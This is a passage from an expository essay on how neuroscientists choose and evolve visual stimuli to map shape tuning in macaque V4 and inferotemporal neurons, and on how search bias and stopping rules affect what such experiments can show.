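A single best shape can't show which of its features the cell responds to. It may have inherited a ridge on the left, a dent at the top and a pointed base, even though the cell responds only to the ridge. The morphs separate these features. If the cell responds as well to descendants without the dent as to the parent, but less to descendants with a flattened ridge, then the ridge matters and the dent does not. After the reduction in Tanaka's experiments, a person chose which variants of the pear to draw. An evolutionary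 algorithm produces hundreds of variants during the search, and a computer can compare them all at once.

To make the comparison, Yamane and colleagues described each shape as a collection of surface fragments, recording each fragment's position relative to the object's centre, the direction it faces, and its curvature. A surface can curve by different amounts in different directions, so they used two numbers for curvature, the largest and the smallest at that point. These are equal on a ball and have opposite signs on a saddle. On a cylinder, one of them is zero because the surface is straight along its length. Pasupathy and Connor had described flat outlines by position and curvature in their work on V4, and these measures extend that description to solid objects.

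The response model has two Gaussian hills in this space of fragments. For any shape, *A* gives how well it matches the first hill, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one, and *B* gives the same for the second. The predicted response is

*R* = *a* · *A* + *b* · *B* + *c* · *AB*

The weights *a* and *b* measure how much each fragment contributes on its own, and *c* measures the extra response when both are present, the same difference calculated for the pear cell.

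For the second example cell in the paper, the fitted equation was *R* = 0.4*A* + 0.0*B* + 49.0*AB*. The first fragment alone should evoke a response of 0.4, the second alone should evoke none, and both together should evoke 49.4. The table compares this model with two hypothetical cells. One adds its inputs, with *R* = 25*A* + 25*B*. The other receives an input of 49 from each fragment and fires in proportion to the amount by which its total input exceeds a threshold of 49.

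| Match to first fragment | Match to second fragment | Fitted model of the example cell | Imaginary adding cell | Imaginary threshold cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49.4 | 50 | 49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 24.9 | 37.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 0 |

All three respond almost equally to the best shape, so a search that found only that shape could not distinguish them. Removing one fragment from it identifies the adding cell. The threshold cell differs clearly from the fitted model only for shapes that half-match both fragments, so the search must sample partial matches as well as the best shape.

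However, the equation has no term for a threshold, so fitting it to a threshold cell will put nearly all the weight on *AB*, the closest term available. The weight of 49.0 is therefore good evidence that, among the shapes tested, this cell responded strongly only to those with both fragments, but weaker evidence that it multiplies two signals.

### How good were the models?

Yamane and colleagues recorded from 250 neurons and fitted models based on two surface fragments to 95 of them. For these 95, the mean correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.57. The models accounted for only 32% of the explainable variance, which is the variance left after subtracting an estimate of the noise.

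A good fit can also be partly an accident of the sample, because a model with two hills in a space of many dimensions has many parameters to adjust. Pasupathy and Connor checked their fits by predicting the responses to shapes left out of them. That check is too lenient for an evolutionary search, where a shape held back for testing probably has a parent and several siblings among the shapes used for fitting. A model can predict the cell's response to that shape from its responses to the relatives, even if the fitted fragments have nothing to do with what drives the cell.

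For 16 cells, Yamane and colleagues tested the models on a second lineage, which had started from its own random shapes. They fitted a model to each lineage and used it to predict the responses to the other. In an example cell, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.63. If the ridge in the earlier example had been inherited but had no effect on the cell's response, a model built on ridges would have failed in the other lineage.

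This is a much harder test than predicting siblings, and the example cell did well on it. Each correlation corresponds to 40% to 45% of the variation in the other lineage's responses, noise included. But 16 cells are only about a sixth of those modelled. Two full lineages take around 83 minutes at the pace worked out above, so the test favours cells that can be recorded for a long time. An experimenter might also stop a search when the lineages agree.

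### Solid shape or a pattern of light?

A cell that responds to a picture of a solid shape may be responding to a two-dimensional feature of the picture, such as the shape's outline or the positions of the light and dark patches created by its shading. An evolutionary search could raise the cell's response by changing these features, even if the cell were not sensitive to depth at all. The search alone therefore can't establish that the cells represent solid shape, so Yamane and colleagues ran separate controls afterward.

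The controls either change the flat image while leaving the solid shape alone, or remove depth information while keeping as much of the image as possible. Moving the light source, for example, moves the bright and dark patches but does not change the object. A cell tuned to a dark patch on the left should then switch to other shapes, while a cell tuned to a bulge should keep its preference. According to *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation*, which describes a computer model of how the visual system separates objects from their background, the cells' tuning survived a range of changes to low-level image properties such as shading, but became less specific when the experimenters removed depth cues.

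Together, these results are consistent with cells combining several depth cues into an estimate of the surface. A cell that responded only to the outline would have kept its tuning when the depth cues were removed. Although the tuning declined, it did not vanish in every cell, so the flat image may also contribute. *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing* contrasts this finding with work by Kovács and colleagues, who found consistent tuning to flat caricatures of solid shapes, and with the well-known responses of IT cells to line drawings. It concludes that IT carries information about both solid and flat shape, and that it is unclear which comes first.

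The disagreement may partly reflect the stimuli. If a solid shape and its silhouette share the outline that a cell prefers, the cell will probably rank a set of silhouettes in much the same order as the solid versions. An experimenter who used only silhouettes would then see consistent tuning, even if the cell responded twice as strongly to the solid versions. To test for a preference for solid shapes, the experimenter has to show the same cell each shape in both forms. Srinath (2019) did this with evolved shapes in *Solid Shape Processing in Area V4* and found that about 70% of V4 neurons preferred the solid version.

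### Sharper contours in V4

A laboratory can use the same procedure to study a new question by replacing only the generator. In *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011) returned to flat contours and recorded from 165 V4 neurons. They combined random shapes with adaptive sampling to reduce bias and explore an unlimited range of outlines.

Some cells preferred dents beyond the range of the fixed set from 2001, and an adaptive search could test those dents. If a cell responds more strongly as a dent deepens, the search produces descendants with deeper dents until the response levels off or falls.

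Carlson and colleagues found that V4 responses were strongly weighted towards contours with acute curvature, whether it pointed outwards or inwards. This agrees with the 2001 finding that many cells preferred sharp corners, and extends it to sharp dents, which the earlier cells were not tested with. It also weakens the objection that the fixed set used in 2001 contained so many tight projections that there were few alternatives for the cells to respond to. The evolutionary search could have moved towards gentle curves but moved towards sharp ones, which is better evidence that the preference is a property of the cells and not of the stimulus set.

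The reason V4 favours sharp curvature is less obvious, since most of the outline of a natural object is gently curved. To look for an answer, Carlson and colleagues trained simulated V4 populations on the contours of natural objects. When they put no limit on how many simulated cells could be active, most cells became tuned to low curvature, unlike real V4 cells. They then imposed sparseness, which means that only a few cells respond strongly to any one object. As they tightened this constraint, the tuning shifted gradually towards acute bulges and dents, until it matched the recordings.

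This is plausible because signaling a rare feature takes less activity than signaling a common one. Suppose that at a given position on an outline, the curve is gentle in 90% of objects and sharp in 10%. A cell that signals gentle curves fires for nine objects out of ten, and a cell that signals sharp ones fires for one in ten. Both distinguish the same two cases, so each carries 0.47 bits of information per object, but the second cell does it with a ninth of the activity. Its firing also narrows down the possible objects much further. Carlson and colleagues accordingly describe acute curvature as uncommon but diagnostic.

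The simulation shows that a pressure towards sparse activity is enough to produce this distribution of tuning, but not that this pressure shaped V4. The experimenters could vary the strength of the constraint, and some other requirement, such as telling similar objects apart, might shift the simulated cells' tuning in the same direction. The tuning measured in the recordings does not depend on this explanation.

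### Skeletons under the surface

The surface fragments of 2008 left most of the variation in IT responses unexplained, possibly because surfaces are the wrong description for some cells. Theorists had long proposed that the visual system represents an object by its medial axis, a kind of skeleton. This axis consists of the centres of all the spheres that fit inside the object and touch its surface in at least two places. A sausage's medial axis is a line down the middle, and a person's is roughly a stick figure. Recordings, however, had suggested that neurons represent outlines and surfaces.

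Those recordings had mostly used shapes designed around outlines and surfaces, so they could hardly have favoured skeletons. Hung, Carlson and Connor (2012), in *Medial axis shape coding in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, built each shape by wrapping a surface around a random skeleton of connected limbs. The search could then alter both the surface and the skeleton, for instance by bending a limb or attaching it elsewhere.

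Such changes matter because a shape's axis and surface usually vary together. A long thin limb has a nearly straight axis and a nearly cylindrical surface, so a cell that responds to one will seem to respond to the other. Suppose a cell depends only on the axis, and a certain surface fragment correlates with that axis at 0.8 across the set of shapes. If the correct axis model predicts the responses with a correlation of 0.6, the incorrect surface model will still reach 0.48, which is a small difference given noisy data from one cell. Thickening a limb while keeping its axis in place, or bending it while keeping the same rounded tip, breaks the correlation between axis and surface.

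Hung and colleagues found explicit coding of the medial axis in IT, but the cells formed a continuum from skeletal to surface tuning, and most responded to a configuration that included both kinds of component. For example, a cell might need two limbs meeting at a certain angle and a particular curvature near the joint. Hung and colleagues suggest that this mixture would be especially useful for representing animals, whose shapes combine a jointed skeleton with distinctive surfaces.

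The finding helps explain some of the models' earlier failures, since a surface model would capture only half of what such a cell responds to. It is unclear how widely the finding holds. *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing* accepts that IT cells may be tuned to a three-dimensional medial axis but calls the evidence limited.

### From objects to landscapes

All these generators drew bounded shapes seen from outside. Nearly every experiment on IT had also used such shapes, because physiologists thought the region was specialized for objects. Brain-imaging studies had indicated that landscapes and rooms were represented in the parahippocampal cortex and along the dorsal pathway, the other major route out of the early visual areas. Nobody had tested this division by recording from single cells in anterior IT while showing a monkey shapes on the scale of an environment.

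Vaziri, Carlson and colleagues (2014), in *A channel for 3D environmental shape in anterior inferotemporal cortex*, widened the generator to include environments as well as objects. Their monkeys viewed abstract three-dimensional shapes in stereo on a large screen. The shapes ranged from small, closed objects to open surfaces like landscapes and cave-like interiors that seemed to surround the viewer. *Channels for objects and environments in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, a dissertation on the same research, explains that the stimuli varied continuously in scale across this range, and that adaptive sampling made it possible to explore such a large space.

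The continuum makes the comparison fair. An experimenter who picks ten objects and ten landscapes may happen to pick objects that suit a particular cell and landscapes that don't. In an adaptive search, the shapes at each end of the continuum can improve over the generations, so the search compares the cell's responses to well-developed examples of both.

The results differed between two parts of anterior IT. In STSv, the part in the lower bank of the superior temporal sulcus, most neurons responded more strongly to objects, as expected. In TEd, the dorsal part of TE on the neighbouring surface of the brain, most responded more strongly to environments, which Vaziri and colleagues call surprising. Anatomists had already described the two areas as separate channels based on their connections, but this was the first functional difference found between them. The channels are also extensively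 connected with each other, so the brain could combine the shapes of objects and their surroundings in anterior IT.

A landscape fills more of the visual field than an object does, and TE cells have large receptive fields, so a cell might prefer landscapes just because they put more contours in its receptive field. The dissertation reports extensive tests of this kind of explanation, and they confirmed that the selectivity for environments depended critically on three-dimensional shape.

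These cells are in the dorsal part of TE, where Tanaka had described columns using critical features derived from models of animals and plants. The new result doesn't contradict the existence of columns, because a cell that prefers a cave may still respond reliably to a certain rounded shape, and so may its neighbours. But it does suggest that many of those critical features were far from the cells' preferred stimuli. Simplifying a plant could not have produced a cave, and neither could an evolutionary search confined to closed shapes. After 42 minutes, such a search would still have produced only an object, though a better one, for a cell that preferred landscapes. Later physiologists made the search much broader by evolving whole images with deep generative networks, which had learned from photographs what pictures tend to look like.

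## How far did the choice of stimuli decide the answer?

The landscape cells that Vaziri and colleagues found had gone unnoticed for more than forty years because nearly every earlier experiment on IT had used bounded shapes. This is an example of search bias, in which the choice of stimuli, steps or cells, rather than the neuron, determines the result.

Bias can come from the images a search starts with, the changes it allows, the generator that draws the shapes, the cells the experimenter keeps, and the words used to describe the result. Physiologists have returned to the same question with different stimuli several times since 2000 to see how much this bias mattered, and some of the older answers held up much better than others.

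### Five places where bias gets in

Laboratories usually start with stimuli they have at hand or have seen work before. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, describe the traditional choice of stimuli as a mixture of intuition, insights from earlier studies, and luck. Gross and colleagues called their own 1972 set "impoverished" compared with both the stimuli they could have used and those that matter to a monkey. Some of their choices had little to do with what drove the cells. Checkerboards worked well on several cells, but the group stopped using them because they made it hard to plot the exact borders of a receptive field. The group would therefore have missed any later cell that preferred checkerboards.

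Experimenters may also test cells in the same study differently. In 1972, Gross and colleagues found that more cells in TE than in the cortex just behind it responded to unusual stimuli. They warned that the cells further back were easier to drive with standard slits, so they had been less inclined to try irregular shapes on them. Such uneven testing could by itself make preferences seem to grow more complex towards the front of the pathway. Suppose 30% of the cells in both areas would respond to some odd shape, and the experimenters try odd shapes on 80% of the TE cells but only 40% of the others. They will find such responses in 24% of the TE cells and 12% of the others. The group gave a similar warning about colour. Of the cells they tested, 15 of 31 in TE and 4 of 21 further back seemed sensitive to it, but white light hardly drove most of the cells they had studied in detail. Kobatake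 and Tanaka later showed cells in every area the same 32 bars and squares and still found a large difference between V2 and TE, so the trend was probably real, although the 1972 counts could not establish it.

A search can also end only at stimuli that its allowed changes can produce. Knoblich and Riesenhuber's face unit seemed to prefer a handle because reduction can only remove things from a picture. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, point to experiments that deformed effective stimuli instead of simplifying them, creating versions that a physiologist who only simplifies would never see. Neurons often responded even better to these distorted versions than to the originals.

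Physiologists can miss a property of the cells entirely because of how they generate their shapes. Earlier studies had concluded that neither V4 nor posterior IT encodes three-dimensional shape to any significant degree. According to Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, those studies used a limited set of curved surfaces with sharply cut edges, which bulged towards or away from the viewer at one orientation. These surfaces looked more like bent card than solid bodies. Srinath and colleagues drew complete solid bodies instead, and concluded that V4 does encode three-dimensional shape to a significant degree.

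Experimenters also choose which cells to keep. Yamane and colleagues fitted their models to 95 of 250 neurons, so the code they describe covers only those 95. Bruno Olshausen and David Field made a broader version of this complaint in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). Electrodes more easily pick up large cells that fire often than small or quiet ones, and physiologists looking for a visual response tend to move on from cells that give none. Olshausen and Field multiplied the share of V1 neurons that physiologists had properly characterized by the share of the responses that models could explain, and estimated that roughly 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. The estimate is rough, but it concerns the area where physiologists had the best stimuli. The problem is worse in V4 and IT, where experimenters often select cells using the same kind of stimulus they are studying.

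Finally, researchers have to describe the result in words. In a textbook chapter, *From the Highest Echelons of Visual Processing to Cognition*, Kreiman objects to labels such as "this neuron likes faces" or "this neuron likes curved shapes", because a cell may respond best to a combination of features that no phrase describes. Labels do harm when experimenters use them to choose the next test. If an experimenter calls a cell a hand cell, the next pictures will be hands, gloves and combs, and a very different image that drives the cell better will go untested. Images evolved by a computer also have to be described. Yong (2019), reporting on the work of Ponce and colleagues, raised the risk of a "glorified Rorschach test", in which researchers see what they want to see. The team used a separate algorithm to check that the evolved images they saw as face-like resembled faces more than other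 photographs do. This check helps with faces, but most images don't fit an agreed category that they could be compared with.

### A thousand photographs in twenty minutes

Showing many more images makes the starting set less arbitrary. This was impractical at five seconds per presentation, but IT cells can respond selectively to much shorter ones. In *The Speed of Sight* (2001), Keysers, Xiao and colleagues showed monkeys continuous streams of unrelated pictures, each lasting between 14 and 222 milliseconds, while recording from temporal-lobe cells selective for complex patterns such as faces. Even at the fastest rate, 72 pictures a second, 65% of the cells remained selective.

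Tanaka's group used rapid presentation to record the responses of 674 IT cells to 1,084 objects, and Kiani, Esteky and colleagues published the responses in 2007. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2014) describe the recordings in *Dimensionality of Object Representations in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*. Each colour photograph showed one object on a grey background for 105 milliseconds, with up to 60 photographs in a row and no gaps between them. The experimenters tested each cell with 1,271 images on average, typically showing each image ten times. That many presentations take about 22 minutes at this speed, but would have taken nearly 18 hours at five seconds each.

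When pictures are shown this quickly, the response to one can run into the next. Lehky and colleagues excluded the 15% of presentations in which the cell was still firing strongly during the first 50 milliseconds, too soon for the new picture to be the cause. They kept every cell that stayed isolated for the whole session, whether or not it was selective, and so avoided a form of cell selection that affects most of the earlier studies.

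Tanaka reported in the 2017 lecture that responses across the population reflected the categories of the objects and even the hierarchy of those categories. To study the columns, his group also showed a fixed set of 850 photographs, 50 from each of 17 categories, while recording about 50 cells in one small region of IT. Most pairs of cells preferred the same categories. Within a shared category, many pairs also responded to the same objects, but others showed no similarity or even complementary preferences.

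Fujita and colleagues tested neighbouring cells with one cell's critical feature and found that they shared feature preferences. When tested with a broad set of photographs, neighbours mostly prefer the same categories, but only some share preferences among the members of a category. The two findings are compatible, and Tanaka proposed that groups of cells with different preferred features, all useful for the same category, lie close together. But neither set of stimuli could have produced both findings, because variants of one shape do not sample categories and a set of photographs rarely isolates a feature.

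### How many kinds of change does IT respond to?

Lehky and colleagues used the same recordings to estimate how many independent features IT cells represent. They took the 806 photographs used to test all 674 cells and treated each photograph as a point with 674 coordinates, one for each cell's response. If two cells always responded alike, one of their coordinates would be redundant. The points therefore occupy fewer dimensions than there are cells.

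To find that number, they used principal components analysis, which picks out the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. They repeated the analysis after shuffling the responses and counted the directions that carried more of the variation in the real data than in the shuffled data. There were 52, which together accounted for 59% of the variation. An unrelated method, which measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance, gave 40.

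The estimated number of dimensions depended on how many photographs and cells were used. Lehky and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation on thousands of smaller samples, plotted how the estimate grew with sample size, and extended the curves towards unlimited numbers of both. Using two formulas for the curve, each fitted in two orders, they got 80, 87, 97 and 105. Their final estimate was 93 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 11.

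If this is right, 806 varied photographs revealed a little over half of the dimensions. The tuning functions that Pasupathy and Connor fitted to V4 cells had two to four dimensions. A grid can't cover 100 dimensions, because even two values on each would give 2^100 combinations.

A hundred features would also be enough to explain why physiologists so rarely find two cells with the same preference. Lehky and colleagues suggest that each cell combines several features, and calculate that choosing five out of 100 gives about 9 billion possibilities. But they count each set of five once for every possible order. Counting each set only once gives about 75 million, which is still far more than the number of cells anyone has recorded.

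The figure of 93 is much less certain than its standard deviation suggests, because the standard deviation only measures how far the four extrapolations differ. Lehky and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish a curve that levels off from one that rises forever. They argue that the curve must level off because the retina has a limited number of receptors, but that argument does not establish where. Rescaling the responses so that every photograph evoked the same overall amount of activity raised the count from 52 to 63. All the photographs showed isolated objects, so the estimate probably misses any dimensions along which IT cells distinguish landscapes. It is best taken as a rough size for the space of objects.

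### V4 after decades of flat shapes

Srinath and colleagues returned to the old question of which shapes drive a V4 cell, but used three-dimensional shapes with limbs, joints and rounded ends. Each search started with 80 random shapes, split into two lineages of 40, and then derived new shapes from the most effective ones, as in the earlier work on IT.

In each later generation, they also showed ten of the most effective shapes as a matt solid, a polished solid, a bright silhouette and a dark silhouette, so they could compare the same cell's responses to solid and flat versions of the same outline. Their index is the summed response to the solid versions minus the summed response to the flat ones, divided by the larger sum. It is 0 if both work equally well, 0.5 if the flat versions evoke half as much firing as the solid ones, and negative if the flat ones work better.

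Of 143 V4 cells, 94 (66%) had an index above zero. Srinath and colleagues' summary more cautiously says that roughly half of V4 neurons respond more to solid shape, and many indices were indeed close to zero. One example cell, with an index of 0.57, responded about twice as strongly to solids. It preferred a straight limb with a bulbous end pointing to the lower left.

As with the evolved shapes in IT, the cells might have been responding to patches of light and dark, so Srinath and colleagues ran several controls. In 11 cells that preferred solids, they varied the contrast, and the mean index fell from 0.46 to 0.26 but stayed above zero. Another test, also on 11 cells, used random-dot stereograms. These are pairs of dot patterns, one for each eye, that together show a shape in depth, though neither pattern alone contains shading or an outline. The mean index was 0.21, compared with 0.37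 in the main experiment. The monkeys also saw some of the shapes rendered as chrome or glass, and 20 of 25 cells still responded more, on average, to the shape that had been best in the search than to the worst one. The preference is therefore not just a response to shading, although contrast or shading seems to contribute to it, judging by the lower indices.

This search had its own bias towards solid shapes, because the computer selected shapes only by the responses to their solid versions. If a cell's favourite silhouette did not match any solid that evoked a strong response, the search would probably have missed it. Srinath and colleagues explain that they could not find a way to turn random flat shapes into solids with natural outlines. They also give two reasons to think that the bias made little difference. First, most cells ranked the solid and flat versions in much the same order,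 so finding the best shape of one kind should lead to the best of the other. Second, they used a microscope to film the activity of many neighbouring V4 cells while showing the monkeys a fixed set of L-shaped and C-shaped figures, each in a solid and a flat version. Although these figures had not been evolved, the experiment found a similar mixture of preferences, and the cells that preferred solids formed separate clusters from those that preferred flat shapes.

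The older results on flat outlines are mostly still valid. An outline is the edge of a solid seen from one side, and the outline's curvature is part of the surface's curvature. A cell that responds to a bulge at the lower left will therefore respond to a silhouette with a bulge there, and Pasupathy and Connor's tuning functions describe those responses correctly. But if a cell prefers solids, the outline that it responds to most strongly is not its preferred stimulus, and testing more silhouettes would not have revealed this.

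### Were simple shapes a mistake?

Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon defended artificial stimuli in *In Praise of Artifice* (2005). They agreed that a theory of vision must eventually predict responses to natural scenes, but argued that natural scenes are poor tools for developing one. In a photograph, many properties vary together, so an experimenter who gets a strong response can't easily tell which property caused it. They recommended building models with controlled artificial stimuli and then testing those models on natural images.

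In an artificial network, researchers can carry out both steps on the same units. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, used AlexNet, an eight-layer network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They showed it 362 shapes from the V4 experiments of 2001 and fitted the curvature model to the responses, as if each unit were a neuron. Then they looked for the photographs that drove the same units best.

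The curvature model fitted many units well, with correlations of up to about 0.78, close to those for the best V4 cells. Training mattered, because only 14% of the units reached a correlation of 0.5 in a copy of the network with random connections. For some middle-layer units, responses to the photographs were consistent with the description in terms of outlines. For example, one unit that preferred a sharp corner pointing upwards responded most to photographs of wolves' ears and church steeples.

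For other units, the model gave a good fit but a misleading description. Its fit to one second-layer unit had a correlation of 0.78, and the unit appeared to prefer a sharp corner at the upper left of a shape. The photographs showed that it responded instead to lines at a particular orientation, which shapes with a long edge running up to a point at the upper left happened to contain. Moving all the shapes 13 pixels to the left also completely changed the order in which they drove the unit, although it still responded strongly there. This agrees with Rust and Movshon's recommendation, since the natural images exposed an error that the artificial set could not.

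The photographs also evoked stronger responses. Pospisil and colleagues took the ten units in each layer that behaved most like curvature-tuned V4 cells and compared the best of 50,000 photographs with the best of the 362 shapes.

| Layers of AlexNet | Response to the best photograph, relative to the best shape |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | About 2 times |
| 6 and 7 | 4 to 5 times |
| 8 (the category labels) | More than 8 times |

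This comparison favours the photographs, since there were 138 times as many of them. Even if a unit's responses to photographs and to shapes followed the same bell curve, the best of 50,000 photographs would lie about 1.4 times as far above the average as the best of 362 shapes. With 362 of each, the shapes drove units in the first five layers, which are convolutional, over a similar or larger range than the photographs did. From the sixth layer onwards, the shapes' range was a half to a third of the photographs'. Srinath and colleagues found that the third layer matches V4 best. If the comparison between the network and the brain holds, simple shapes were a reasonable choice for V4 but a poor one for the end of the pathway.

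Pospisil and colleagues conclude that artificial stimuli can reveal an important part of a unit's selectivity even when they vary only a minority of the features it responds to. For example, the output unit for the category "red wolf" preferred simple shapes with upward-pointing corners like ears. The corners affect that unit's response, but testing it with simple shapes alone would not show how fur, colour or background affect it.

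Pospisil and colleagues also selected their units, excluding those whose responses were sparser than those of V4 cells. Of all the units, 13% did not respond to any of the shapes and 7% responded to only one. Some of the excluded units may well need a texture or colour and so not respond to a plain white shape. In their published reply to the journal's reviewers, Pospisil and colleagues write that electrophysiologists still have no accepted model of what V4 does, and that laboratories with very different experiments propose models that sometimes contradict one another. Search bias would produce this kind of disagreement.

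### Letting a network draw the pictures

Ponce and colleagues replaced the hand-designed shape generator with a deep generative network trained on more than a million photographs. The network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a 256-by-256-pixel colour picture. An evolutionary search changes the numbers, and the network gives each resulting picture roughly the colours, textures and contours of a photograph.

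Each search began with 40 random grey textures. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The computer carried the ten best pictures unchanged into the next generation and added 30 new ones, which it made by mixing and mutating the lists of numbers that encoded the earlier pictures. A search lasted one to three hours and up to 250 generations, so it could test about 7,500 new pictures, compared with 500 shapes in a typical search by Yamane and colleagues.

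Ponce and colleagues ran 46 searches in six monkeys, at IT sites that were either single cells or small groups of cells. Firing in response to the evolved pictures changed significantly in 45 of the searches, almost always upwards, while responses to a fixed set of reference pictures stayed level or fell slightly. The best evolved picture evoked a significantly stronger response than the best natural one in 24 searches and a significantly weaker response in one. The other 21 showed no significant difference. The search did, however, have more attempts than the natural images at finding an effective picture.

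One cell in posterior IT shows what the new method adds. Three searches on different days each produced a brown object with a smaller, rounder, pink or brown region on top that contained several small dark spots. When Ponce and colleagues showed the cell 2,550 natural images, five of the ten best were of a monkey's head and torso. The evolved pictures contain the colours and arrangement that those five photographs share, but don't depict a monkey. A physiologist with only the photographs might have called it a monkey cell. Two days after one of the searches, pictures from its later generations still evoked stronger responses than those from its early ones, so the improvement was not just measurement noise.

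The exception was a site that responded slightly more, by four spikes a second, to photographs of the animals' daily caretaker, who wore a mask and gown. The evolved pictures bore some resemblance to that person, but it would have been hard to guess this without the photographs, or to tell which parts of the photographs mattered without the evolved pictures.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network as a model of V4 to compute images that should drive chosen recording sites. The images pushed the firing of the targeted V4 sites above naturally occurring levels, a goal the group had described in an earlier conference paper as "stretching" a site's maximal firing rate. They also tried to set the activity of a whole population of sites independently, and reported considerable but imperfect control.

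Tests on network units had suggested that the best of a set of natural images often evokes less than a unit's maximum response, and these experiments confirm this in real cells. They do not overturn the old findings that IT cells respond to complex shapes and V4 cells to curves.

### Does a learned generator remove the bias?

Kreiman's textbook describes the search with a generative network as an "unbiased" way to study tuning. The method removes one source of bias, since nobody has to decide beforehand that curvature, limbs or surfaces matter. But each picture has 196,608 colour values, and the generator sets them all with 4,096 numbers, so it cannot produce most possible pictures. Ponce and colleagues chose it on the sensible assumption that a neuron's preferred images should share the statistics of natural images, because the brain also learns from the natural world.

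The generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from the activity in a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* argues that it is more expressive than most such networks because it can turn lists of numbers absent from its training data into arbitrary patterns that resemble no object. It can probably produce a far wider range of images than any earlier generator, but an experimenter has to search with a different one to find out how much its remaining biases matter.

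Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once on the same recording site. One used the 2019 generator, which tends to produce textures and fragments. The other used BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of whole objects. The pictures from the two searches were mixed in random order, so changes in the monkey's attention or the recording affected both equally. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above that of the first two generations, and completed 154 usable pairs of searches in two monkeys.

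| Area | Successful searches with textures | Successful searches with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

With the object generator alone, V1 cells would have seemed unable to guide a search. Physiologists know this is wrong because they have known for sixty years what drives V1 cells. They have no such knowledge of IT cells. About 40 of the 106 searches in IT failed with each generator, and some of those cells may prefer something that the generator rarely draws.

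The success rates slightly understate the object generator's performance, because in all three areas its first pictures evoked stronger responses than the first textures, which left less room for improvement. By the end of the evolution, however, the textures evoked stronger responses in V1 and V4, and there was no significant difference in posterior IT. A physiologist who had compared only the first batch of each kind would have concluded that V1 and V4 prefer objects.

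In posterior IT, the two searches often ended with very different pictures for the same site. At one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird-like creature on grass, and the two pictures evoked about the same response. Someone who saw only the second picture might have reported that the site preferred birds. Wang and Ponce think the site responded to a curved edge, which forms the bird's neck in one picture and stands nearly alone in the other.

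To test this idea more generally, they estimated which parts of the pictures best predicted the firing in each search. The maps for the two searches agreed more when both came from the same site (median correlation 0.13) than when they came from different sites (0.004). The evolved pictures were also slightly more alike when they came from the same site (similarity 0.414 against 0.397). This is good evidence that the two searches tend to share something local, but much weaker evidence that the shared part explains most of a site's response.

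A learned generator therefore replaces one bias with another, usually weaker one, and a search with a second generator can reveal part of it. If both searches lead to a curved edge, the edge is a better candidate for what the cell responds to than either the bird or the brown surface. But both generators learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and both produce still, flat pictures. Some cells in the 1972 study preferred solid objects to any picture of them, and for a cell like that, both searches could lead to the same feature and still miss the stimulus that drives it best.

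## When is there reason to stop searching?

A physiologist who has used two different generators to evolve images for a neuron could still try a third. The search has to end at some point, and how much one can learn about the neuron from the final image depends partly on why the search ended.

| Why the search ended | What this shows | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter lost the cell | Nothing beyond the responses already measured | The next image might have been better |
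| The response stopped rising | The method was no longer finding improvements | A local optimum, or a change in the cell |
| Nothing more could be removed | Every simplification tried lowered the response | A better image that is more complicated or quite different |
| The grid was exhausted | Every shape in the set had the same chance | A peak between the shapes or beyond the edge of the set |
| A set number of generations had run | A lucky response did not trigger the stop | The response may still have been rising |
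| Independent lineages agreed | The result does not depend on one random start | A better image that this method rarely reaches |

The experimenter can lose the cell at any time. Benda, Gollisch and colleagues (2007) remark in *From response to stimulus*, a review of experiments that choose each stimulus from earlier responses, that it is easier to lose a recording than to establish one. Stopping when the cell is lost, or after a preset number of generations, has the advantage that the experimenter doesn't choose the moment based on the response. Someone who stops as soon as the response looks high enough will often stop on a measurement that was high by chance.

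If every search stops after the same number of generations, some will end further from the cell's best image than others. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* reports how many generations a search took to reach half of its final response. The medians in two monkeys were 10.5 and 12.0 at the border of V1 and V2, and 17.5 and 16.4 in IT. Suppose the gap between a cell's response and its maximum halves every 10.5 generations at the V1/V2 border and every 17.5 in IT. After 30 generations, the search would have closed 86% of the gap for the V1/V2 cell and 70% for the IT cell.

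### What "best" can mean

An experimenter who calls a stimulus the best may mean that no small change improves it (a local claim) or that no better stimulus exists (a global claim). A third, predictive claim is that a function fitted to the responses also predicts the responses to new stimuli. A function can predict well and still put the peak in the wrong place, as with the cells whose responses were still rising at the edge of the tested range.

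Testing whether an evolved image is a local optimum takes many presentations. Raising and lowering each of the 4,096 numbers behind one of Ponce and colleagues' pictures would take 8,192, without any repeats. A typical search has only 1,000 to 3,000, which take 20 to 40 minutes (Wang and Ponce, 2022, *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*). Nobody has therefore checked an evolved image in every direction. In their 2026 study with two generators, Wang and Ponce found that tuning around the evolved images could be bell-shaped or look like a ramp, depending on how close the search had come to the features the neuron preferred. On a ramp, a further change in the same direction would still raise the response.

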